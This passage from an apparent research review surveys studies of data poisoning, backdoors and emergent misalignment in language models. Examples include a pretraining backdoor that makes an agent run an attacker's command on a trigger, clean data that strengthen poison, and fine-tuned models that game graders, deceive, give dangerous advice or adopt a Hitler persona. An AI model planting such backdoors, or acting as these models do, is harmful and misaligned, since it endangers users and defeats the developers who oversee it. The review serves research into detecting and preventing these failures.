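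The order of the examples mattered more in fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came first, a long run of clean ones brought the attack's success rate close to zero. In pretraining, further clean text weakened the backdoor slowly, and how slowly depended on how the team had distributed the poisoned text. The team compared only three distributions, too few to establish a pattern.

Examples aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models to answer in English even when the question was in German. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a similar treatment cut it almost to zero in Pythia. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, ordinary preference training on clean data, which teaches a model to favour better responses over worse ones, also disabled a backdoor planted during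 fine-tuning. These results suggested that the normal training steps after pretraining might remove many backdoors by themselves.

### A backdoor that survived clean training

More poisoned data can leave a more durable backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by writing computer commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to issue a command that would run the attacker's program on the user's machine.

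In the most successful version, the trigger was a kind of ordinary text that could appear in a user's request. The main reported success rate for the largest model is 92.7%, but a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 sampled answers contained the command.

| Parameters | Single answers with the command | Prompts with the command at least once in 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% |
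| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% |

One measure matters when an attacker gets many attempts and needs only one success, while the other, in the middle column, shows how the agent usually behaves. All three models saw the same amount of poison and of clean text, so the increase comes from model size. However, the figures are averages over three runs per size, and at 1.7 billion parameters the runs ranged from 24% to 84% on the more lenient measure.

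With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's figures were only 1.8% and 10.5%. The successes were also concentrated on certain prompts, because the model had learned the exception for some contexts and hardly at all for others. In one run, 4% of individual answers contained the command. If every prompt had been equally vulnerable, 73% of them would have produced it at least once in 32 tries, but only 20% did.

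Clean training didn't remove the backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary-text trigger, the lenient measure was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It was only 30% right after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, so a test at that point would have underestimated the danger. On prompts without the trigger, the finished agents almost never issued the command, and they scored as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tasks.

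It isn't clear why this backdoor survived when others faded, because the experiments differ in behaviour, dose and later training, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The preference training in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* covered the same kind of harmful requests that its backdoor exploited, and Souly and colleagues trained directly against switching to German. Hu and colleagues' later training never showed the agent what to do when the trigger appeared.

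Hu and colleagues also tested smaller doses, with a single run each, and the results complicate the idea that poisoning takes a constant number of documents. On the lenient measure, 250 documents produced no successes in any of the five combinations of model size and trigger. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string, the success rate was 20% at a poisoned share of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The last two rates are probably indistinguishable. At 50,000 documents, the success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, though each had a different amount of clean text.

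This doesn't refute Souly and colleagues, because the tasks differ. Producing gibberish straight after a trigger is simpler than issuing an exact command in a new format after three more stages of training. The documents used by Souly and colleagues were also longer. They averaged 1,680 tokens, while those used by Hu and colleagues averaged about 200, judging by the shares and counts they report, so 250 of the longer documents contain roughly as much text as 2,100 of the shorter ones. Writing style had a large effect too. At the same 0.1% share, the first style of document gave 92.7% and a second gave 3.2%. A number like 250 therefore applies only to the behaviour and kind of document tested.

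### Clean data that strengthen the poison

In all these experiments, clean data either weaken a backdoor or have no effect on it. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where clean data make the poison work. The title refers to homeopathy, whose practitioners believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Their main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through data that seem unrelated to it. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, instructed to answer only in German. The team asked it to continue lists of numbers, using prompts in which the user was called Michael. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers, so the data contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these lists and gave it everyday prompts, such as a request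 for a short story.

After training on 5,000 of the teacher's lists, the student never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written, without the German instruction, for users with no name or a name other than Michael. This cut the poisoned share of the data from 100% to under 5%, but the student now answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

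Adding data also lengthens training, so Clarke and colleagues checked whether the extra training explained the effect. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of updates still gave 0%. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones gave at most 4%. When they removed the names from all the examples, the effect disappeared in all nine set-ups they tried.

In another set of runs they fixed the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. German answers to Michael rose from 0% with no poison to a peak of 58.7% at a share of 30%, then fell back to 0% when every list was poisoned. An independent repeat showed the same rise and fall, but it gave 36.7% at that share and peaked at a share of 35%, so the position and height of the peak are uncertain. With this pattern, neither a lower nor a higher poisoned share is always safer, and a test that used only poisoned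 lists would wrongly suggest that the poison was harmless.

There was still a minimum number. With 100,000 clean lists, the results at the end of training were:

| Poisoned lists | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18% |
| 650 | 33% |
| 1,500 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 72% |

Most of the change occurs between 400 and 1,500 poisoned lists, or about 0.4% to 1.5% of the data. The minimum number needed also depends on the batch size, which was 128 in these runs. With 500 poisoned lists and batches of 64 or fewer, the student never learned the trait, even though it received more updates. The threshold was near an average of one poisoned list per batch. For the same reason, adding enough clean data weakened the effect of a small number of poisoned lists. With 500 poisoned lists, two runs with 50,000 clean lists both peaked at 16%, while two with 200,000 reached 0% and 2%.

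Gemma 3, a smaller open model from Google, showed the same effect, with German answers rising from 0% to 98.7%. It could also learn the trait from poisoned examples alone, but only with about 50,000 or more of them. Clean data seem to matter most when there is enough poison to teach the trait when mixed with clean data, but not enough to teach it alone.

### Bird names, reward hacking and digits

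The effect also occurs without hidden signals from a teacher. In a second experiment, the poison was 600 requests from Michael for the name of a bird, each answered with an obsolete name from an 1838 book. Earlier work had found that such answers can push a model into a general 19th-century persona. With the poison alone, Qwen3-8B adopted this persona in only 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When the team added 20,000 requests from James and Alice, answered with names still in use, the figure rose to 71.9%. These percentages are probably too high, because the AI judge that scored the answers was lenient. A human who checked 220 of its positive verdicts on Gemma found a coherent persona in just over half.

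The third version concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the stated criterion, for instance by filling a definition with keywords. Each came with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers sometimes add such an instruction, called an inoculation prompt, hoping the model will link the bad behaviour to the request and behave well when the instruction is absent. The clean examples were normal answers given under a normal instruction. Every dataset had 970 examples.

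Under the inoculation prompt, the untrained model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4.3% of the time. This rose to 6.7% after training on poison alone, and to 15.7% after training on a dataset with 20% poison. Under the normal instruction, the rate for the model trained on 20% poison stayed at 4.5%. The well-behaved examples had made the inoculation prompt a trigger for misaligned answers. This is a small case of conditional misalignment, where a model misbehaves only on prompts that resemble its training.

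The last version used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also included 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. This rose to 60.5% after they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%.

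On the digits 0 to 4, by contrast, the network fine-tuned without the clean images called 83.5% of unpatched images a 7, because every 0 to 4 in its fine-tuning data carried that label. The network fine-tuned with them classified unpatched digits correctly and made the error only on patched ones. The clean data therefore turned a general failure into a backdoor, which spread to digits that had never been poisoned. Accuracy on unpatched images would have shown the improvement but not the backdoor.

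The type of clean data matters as much as the amount. In the number and bird experiments, adding general instructions and answers instead of clean lists or bird names had no effect. For reward hacking, the general data raised the share of misaligned answers to 9.7%, while mathematics problems didn't raise it. The clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones in task and format but lack the trigger and the trait.

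This may explain why Souly and colleagues saw no such effect. Even their smallest GPT-3.5 Turbo dataset for the German backdoor contained over 800 ordinary questions with English answers, which already provided a contrast. In the Llama runs, they paired every poisoned example with a refused request that lacked the trigger. More clean data would then have added little.

### Why contrast helps

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a standard method that fits a weighted sum to data by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The penalty represents fine-tuning's tendency to stay close to the original model. In this model, the strength of the trait in an answer depends on two features, the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). The task feature is much larger because the task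 shapes the whole prompt and answer, while the trigger is a single name.

Suppose that the task feature has size 1 and the trigger feature has size 0.3, and that every poisoned example has a trait of strength 1. If the weights are *t* for the task and *g* for the trigger, fitting the poison requires

t + 0.3g = 1.

Many pairs of weights satisfy this condition. Putting all the weight on the task gives *t* = 1 and *g* = 0, with a sum of squares of 1. Putting it all on the trigger gives *t* = 0 and *g* = 3.33, with a sum of squares of 11.1. The pair with the smallest sum of squares, 0.917, is *t* = 0.917 and *g* = 0.275. The trigger then contributes 0.3 × 0.275, or about 8% of the trait. If a later chat message mentions Michael but contains no list of numbers, the student shows only that 8%, which may be too weak to change the language of its answer.

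A clean example has the task, no trigger and no trait, so it pushes *t* towards 0. To keep fitting the poison, *g* must rise towards 3.33, and the trigger gets nearly all the credit. With P poisoned and C clean examples, the share of the trait that goes to the trigger is

L = 1 / [1 + c/P + c/(a + qC)].

Here *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants *a* and *c* are the strength of the penalty divided by the squared size of the task feature and of the trigger feature. With a penalty of 10 in the worked case, *a* is 10 and *c* is 111. For 5,000 poisoned examples and *q* = 1, the formula gives:

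| Clean examples added | Share of the trait credited to the trigger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 88% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

The formula accounts for several of the findings. If *q* is 0, clean data have no effect, as with the general instructions. With any amount of clean data, L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/P), so reaching a given L takes a minimum number of poisoned examples. With only ten poisoned examples in the worked case, the limit is again about 8%. If the total is fixed, L is low when the data are nearly all clean or nearly all poisoned, and highest in between. The curve is smooth, so any threshold in the student's answers must come from the step between the trait's inner strength and the language the student writes in.

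Measurements inside two students support the account. Clarke and colleagues measured how the instruction to speak German changes the original model's internal activity, and found a change of size 736. In a student trained only on poisoned examples, activity had shifted in the same direction by 100 for prompts with Michael and by 51 for prompts with other names, so the trait was present but weak, and only loosely tied to the name. In a student trained on the mixture, the shift was 600 for Michael and close to zero for the other names.

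The formula fails in other respects. It implies that poison alone should never work, yet Gemma learned from 50,000 poisoned examples alone. It omits batches, which determined the minimum number. It also omits the training algorithm, although replacing the usual adaptive method with plain gradient descent removed the effect in the German experiment with Gemma. The formula puts the best poisoned share at √q/(1 + √q), which is 50% if the clean and poisoned tasks match exactly. A peak at 30% would require *q* to be about 0.18, which is surprisingly low for prompts that come from the same templates and differ only in a name. Clarke and colleagues present the regression as a simplified hypothesis, and it is best read as explaining the direction of the effect.

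### Whether a safe share exists

In pretraining runs by Halder and colleagues, the loss of general performance followed a power law in the share of poisoned data. A developer could therefore decide how much average damage to tolerate and calculate the maximum safe share of that kind of data.

For a behaviour that depends on context, the share of poisoned examples alone doesn't determine the outcome. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, a dataset with 100% poisoned examples was harmless, one with 5% produced a strong backdoor, and one with 0.4% was harmless. The same share could also have a large effect in a big dataset and none in a small one.

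An absolute number is a better guide when the clean data are varied enough to provide contrast, but it isn't universal either. The 250 documents that worked for gibberish probably wouldn't work for the agent's command, and batch size and learning rate both changed the minimum number needed. A limit on bad examples is meaningful only for a specified behaviour, model, training procedure and set of other data. Developers looking for an unknown backdoor can't specify the behaviour, and the other data change whenever they add a dataset.

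This can happen without an attacker. Developers often train one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. Clarke and colleagues point out that if the model supplying the legal examples, for instance, has an unwanted trait, legal questions could act as the trigger and the other models' outputs as the contrast. The new model might then show the trait only on legal questions. Developers could train a trial model on each source separately and find nothing wrong with any of them.

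UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems, includes a general version of this problem. When training text has distinct parts, such as dialects or types of task, a model can learn a behaviour from the mixture that it would not learn from any one part. UK AISI wants a theory that predicts how large such effects can be, and how they depend on the sizes of the parts, their order and the width of the model. The German experiment is a clear example, with a rate of 0% after training on either part alone and 72% after training on both. The regression formula covers the sizes of the parts in one simple case, but not their order or the width of the model. Clarke and colleagues tested only the digit network and fine-tuning of two small language models, so it remains unknown whether clean text strengthens poison in the same way during pretraining.

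## Fine-tuning on mixtures of good and harmful answers

Harmful fine-tuning data can have much wider effects than a backdoor, changing a model's answers on subjects absent from the data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. When they asked the model about other subjects, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. Several teams have since reported thresholds for it, some in the share of harmful examples and some in the length of training. The reported shares range from a few per cent to 75%, depending on the data, the model and the test questions. Misalignment can emerge quickly during training, but nobody has shown that the change is a phase transition.

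### Scoring emergent misalignment

Following a method introduced by Betley and colleagues, most researchers ask the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and collect many answers to each. Another language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50, which excludes gibberish. The main result is the percentage of coherent answers that are misaligned.

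The cut-offs are arbitrary. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied a similar cut-off between 50 and 90. The misalignment rates changed, but the difference between models before and after fine-tuning kept the same pattern across three tasks and four models. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than any single rate or the exact share of bad data at which a rate first rises above zero.

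A misalignment rate of a few per cent doesn't show that harmful content caused the misalignment, unless a model fine-tuned on similar but harmless data has a lower rate. *Position* (2026), by Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, reports on models fine-tuned on two harmless datasets, one of aesthetic preferences and one of scatological preferences. The judge marked 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) as misaligned for the first dataset and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) for the second. Another team had found a rate of 4.0% after training on deliberately misaligned code.

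### OpenAI's mixtures

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) asked in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* how much of a dataset developers must check to avoid the problem. They used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 user requests in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each request, they generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on the wrong answers in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. For example, after training on bad car-maintenance advice, it suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank.

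The team then kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Subtly wrong health advice caused misalignment when it made up 25% of the data. Insecure code had no visible effect until it reached 75%, where the effect was mild. The team warns that 25% isn't a safe limit, because attackers have changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

Part of the gap between health and code may come from the test. It had 44 questions, ten of which were about health. A model that had learned only to give bad health advice would fail some of these without being broadly misaligned. Models trained on insecure code tended to answer with code, which the judge didn't count as misaligned.

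The threshold also differs between models. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) became clearly deceptive only at about 30% bad data, while Qwen2.5 (7 billion) did so at 2%. A milder decline appeared with only 1% bad data, which cut a model's honesty score by more than 20%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty with 1% to 5% bad data, which became less severe as the share fell. These results fit a gradual rise in dishonesty starting near 0% bad data better than a sudden rise above a safe level.

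### An internal feature that rises first

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a set of 2.1 million. These directions are called features, and many correspond to a recognisable theme.

The team ran the test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then tested which of these changed behaviour by adding each one to the original model's activity and subtracting the most promising ones from the misaligned models' activity. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting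 it from the misaligned models suppressed the bad behaviour.

This suggests why narrow training has broad effects. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. If fine-tuning rewards bad health advice, making a villain character more active is an easy way to reduce the loss, because a villain would give such advice. The other harmful things a villain would do then become more likely too.

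In the mixtures, the toxic persona feature rose substantially with only 5% bad data, for both code and health, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The team proposes monitoring such features as an early warning. The rise also suggests that the internal change begins before the thresholds of 25% and 75% at which it becomes visible. A cut-off can make a steady change look sudden. For example, if alignment scores had a standard deviation of 15 and their average fell steadily from 90 to 75, 60 and 45, the share of answers below a cut-off of 30 would rise from almost nothing to 0.1%, 2% and 16%.

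The early warning has had a fairly easy test, since the team already knew which misbehaviour to look for and chose the feature because it rose in misaligned models. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona feature was still among the 100 that rose most, but a developer would have to recognise it among the others. The feature also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive, so the warning was correct.

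### Checking a claimed threshold at 50%

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, claim that models need at least 50% correct data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers about code, finance, health or law, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. They describe the results inconsistently. According to the abstract, 10% to 25% wrong answers "dramatically degrade domain performance" without affecting moral alignment. In the results section, they call the effect of the same shares on performance and alignment "insignificant", but in the conclusion they warn that both can deteriorate by an order of magnitude.

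The paper's own figures mostly support its results section. For training data with obvious errors, the table shows how many answers the judge rated poor or dangerous, out of about 100 questions in the field the model was trained on.

| Wrong answers in the training data | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
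| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

GPT-4o without any fine-tuning gave four such answers on code and none in the other fields. Training data with 10% wrong answers therefore did no measurable harm by this standard, and 25% did very little. The rise is much steeper above 50%, and is steepest between 50% and 75% for health and between 75% and 90% for law. Because only five shares of wrong answers were tested, these results are evidence of a steep rise but not of a sudden jump.

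In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, the number of answers rated excellent dropped sharply at 10% wrong data, from 89 to 16 in finance and from 78 to 9 in law. But it barely changed when the wrong share rose to 25%, with 14 excellent answers in finance and 5 in law. If errors had caused the drop, more errors should have made it worse. Fine-tuning itself probably caused most of it, perhaps by teaching the model to write plainer answers. A model fine-tuned only on correct answers would settle this, but they didn't train one. The point marked "100% correct" in their graphs is GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The choice of baseline matters. In one comparison in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, 2% bad data lowered honesty by 10% relative to the original model, but by around 40% relative to a model fine-tuned on clean data.

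Emergent misalignment appeared only when most of the training data were bad. Models trained on finance or law gave no harmful answers to unrelated questions when up to half their training answers were wrong. When 75% were wrong, 0% to 9.5% of their answers to unrelated questions were harmful, and this rose to between 22.5% and 46.5% when 90% were wrong. Models trained on code gave no harmful answers to these questions, whatever share of their training answers was wrong. The results for health can't be checked because the published table for that field repeats the finance figures.

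These zeros are weaker evidence than they look. The percentages are consistent with about 40 scored answers per model, so a single harmful answer would add about 2.5 percentage points. Ouyang and colleagues also ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most probable answer, so the top-answer effect may again explain some of the apparent threshold near one half.

### Harm that stays near the theme

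Most of the test questions in these experiments were very different from the bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that this can hide most of the damage. They generated 3,000 fish recipes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 normal recipes for other dishes. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 on mixtures containing 10%, 20% or 30% poisonous recipes.

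The models gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions at any of these shares. The team then changed the questions slightly to give them a sea theme. The GPT-4o model trained on 20% poisonous recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. These answers went beyond poisonous food, so the model had learned a general misalignment that depended on the sea theme. Misalignment on sea-themed questions increased with the share of poisonous recipes.

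In a second experiment, the team mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in proportions covering almost the whole range. They tested each model with and without an instruction to format its answer as Python code.

| Insecure code in the data | GPT-4o, with code instruction | GPT-4.1, with code instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the instruction, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. The dose-response curve for GPT-4o was therefore nearly flat at zero, whereas with the instruction the same models' misalignment rose mostly below 20% insecure code and then levelled off, almost the reverse of a threshold. Even 5% insecure code left models misaligned on prompts that resembled the training data. The toxic persona feature may therefore have risen at 5% in OpenAI's mixtures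 because the models were already misaligned in contexts that nobody tested.

OpenAI's team did see some misalignment on ordinary questions when 75% of the training examples were insecure code. Their result may differ from that of Dubiński and colleagues because the two teams used different clean data. OpenAI mixed insecure code with secure code, so a request for code didn't predict which kind of answer would follow. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with conversations, so the model could learn to behave badly only when asked for code. Clean examples had a similar effect in the experiments on homeopathic learning, where they tied the behaviour more closely to the trigger.

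The averages in the table also hide irregular curves for single questions. When a user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, misalignment under the code instruction peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three key shares, and the difference between peak and trough was larger than chance would explain. On some other questions, misalignment emerged abruptly beyond a certain share. The evidence for these jumps is weaker because they trained only three models for most shares, and with so many curves, a few could appear to jump by chance.

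Harmful training data can also look harmless. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and a reused dataset of 90 questions about personal facts and tastes, with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. One answer named Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions made up 2.9% of the data and all asked for the same unusual answer format. A reviewer who read any one of them would have had no reason to object. After training, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt asked for that format, and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions.

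### Some bad examples matter more than others

Plotting misalignment against the share of bad data assumes that all bad examples are roughly alike. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI tested this assumption in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), using datasets that contained only bad advice. For each example, they estimated an influence score, which measures how closely the parameter change caused by the example lines up with the change that would make harmful answers more likely.

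OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time after it was trained on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The differences were larger in small datasets. Training on one selected 5% of the examples gave a rate of up to 60%, while training on another 5% gave about 20%.

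These runs contained no good advice, so 5% here describes how about 295 examples were chosen, not a contamination fraction. Even so, one dataset produced three times as much misalignment as the other. The contamination fraction alone is therefore not enough to locate a threshold, even for one model and one kind of bad advice.

Training on only 1% of the examples, or 59, had little effect. For the most influential examples, the apparent minimum of somewhere between 59 and 295 arose mostly because training was too short. The team updated the model once per 16 examples, so 59 examples gave it only about four updates, and the learning rate was still climbing to its full value during the first ten. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the most influential 1% until the model had received the usual number of updates, most of the misalignment returned. The least influential 1% still had hardly any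 effect.

The team couldn't explain what made an example influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to have higher influence scores, but selecting examples by these qualities worked less well than selecting them by score. OpenAI's team, by contrast, had found slightly more misalignment from subtle errors than from obvious ones. That difference may come from how OpenAI measured misalignment, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which OpenAI's judge classed as incoherent and excluded. The most influential examples also varied between models, so a list of dangerous examples compiled with one model may not apply to another.

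### Sudden changes during training

Even with a fixed dataset, misalignment might appear suddenly during training. Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change in the simplest models they could make. They used low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them. In the simplest version, the addition to a table of weights is the product of one column and one row. For a 5,000 by 5,000 table, this means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. One such adapter, attached to a single table, was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

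Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned states. They measured how the direction of the adapter's column changed during training. At each step, they took the vectors from the column's current position to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later, and computed the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is −1 if the column moves in a straight line and +1 if it doubles back. A narrow spike in the cosine means that training has abruptly changed direction.

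Arnold and Lörch (2025) measured behaviour directly, using order parameters written in plain English. Each described one aspect of an answer, such as its alignment with human values, and a language model judged how well the outputs fitted the description. Arnold and Lörch also measured how much the outputs had changed overall and calculated how much of that change each aspect explained. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change and declined last, after style and persona had changed most.

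In the perceptron models, a jump in the order parameter is also a jump in generalisation error. But in a language model, a rapid change in the outputs could be mostly a change in tone, so a transition in overall behaviour, or in the adapter's direction, is weak evidence that alignment itself changed suddenly.

### A failed replication

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce the internal signs of a transition. They trained Qwen2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They used both the minimal adapter and a larger one, and tested the model's behaviour every 25 steps.

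Misalignment rose quickly in the first phase. With the minimal adapter, the measure of direction also spiked around step 200, but the spike didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. In the later phases there was no similar spike, and the measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Turner and colleagues had found that the size of the training updates peaked at the transition, but here it had no clear peak linked to misalignment.

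Rao and colleagues used one model and concentrated on one dataset, so they haven't shown that internal transitions never occur. But their results mean that a spike in an adapter's direction isn't a reliable sign of misalignment. The results don't rule out the simpler observation that harmful behaviour can become common over a short stretch of training.

### Misalignment late in training

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how general that observation is. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and trained a second copy of each on secure code as a control. Each model then completed 240 sentences three times, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure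 code described threatening the other person with a gun.

GPT-4o became misaligned, as Betley and colleagues had found. Among the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and the largest Qwen3 model were significantly more misaligned than their controls in both training runs. Three more were significantly more misaligned in only one run. The other seven showed no significant emergent misalignment even when fine-tuned only on insecure code, so they had no threshold share of insecure code at which misalignment appeared.

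When misalignment appeared, it was often after the model had learned most of the task. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment stayed close to the control's for the first 8 of about 40 updates and then fell sharply. By that point the model had acquired 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. Across the seven affected runs, models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint that showed no significant misalignment. In five of the seven, a developer could have avoided the misalignment by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of the skill.

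The delay partly depends on the statistical test. Schreiber and Goldstein define a safe checkpoint as one with no statistically significant difference from the control, so the test would miss a decline that starts small for a while. Their results were also very different with bad medical advice, where all 12 models became misaligned, typically after learning only 39% of the task. None could keep 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. Medical advice overlaps with test questions about safety and harm, so some of this misalignment is the task itself. Loss of truthfulness, a less direct consequence, still came late in most of the affected models.

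Training settings also mattered. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default without changing the data, the gap between the model and its control shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging about separating the task from its side effects. None of the training schedules they tried produced a clearly better-aligned model with a similar or lower training loss. The two findings are compatible if a model can perform the task reliably while its loss is still falling, since early stopping gives up that last reduction in loss. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity in response to a test question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards. Developers could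 use this to decide, before any training, which subjects to test.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models became more misaligned, but they didn't measure whether the misalignment also set in more abruptly, as it would in a phase transition. They also set the learning rate separately for each model, which affects how quickly training progresses. For now, the rapid onset in some runs is best described as a crossover that depends on the model, the subject and the training settings.

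### Equal scores, different behaviour

Each of these curves plots a single number, usually the rate on a few standard questions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous content. It has 3,202 test items, and a model is not scored on those that overlap with its fine-tuning subject. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, for 104 combinations.

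Each score is the change in a behaviour's rate after fine-tuning, divided by the largest increase possible. If a model deceives in 60% of cases before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, the score is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.5. This makes behaviours with different starting rates comparable, but it can make a modest rise look large when the behaviour was already common, as deception was in these models.

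The usual eight questions measured overall misalignment fairly well (their rank correlation with the average over the eight behaviours was 0.84), but they were much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on these questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a score of 0.00 on the questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Fine-tuning on one dataset of bad mathematics also gave a score of 0.00 but raised deception by 0.31.

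The rate on the standard questions can therefore stay at zero as the share of bad examples grows, even while some other behaviour is already becoming more common. Two datasets with the same share of bad examples can also produce models with the same rate on these questions but different faults. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance, although the differences they found between models with identical rates were well beyond the noise from the choice of test items.

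The newer benchmark showed no clear relationship between model size and misalignment, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation for insecure code. Their correlation comes mainly from models above 200 billion parameters, however, and the largest model in the newer benchmark has 70 billion. The two most recent models in the benchmark, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, changed least, with average scores of 0.079 and 0.001. Newer models may be more resistant to misalignment, but Qwen3.8 could also have hardly changed because the adapters reached only part of its unusual architecture.

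### How quickly clean data reverse the effect

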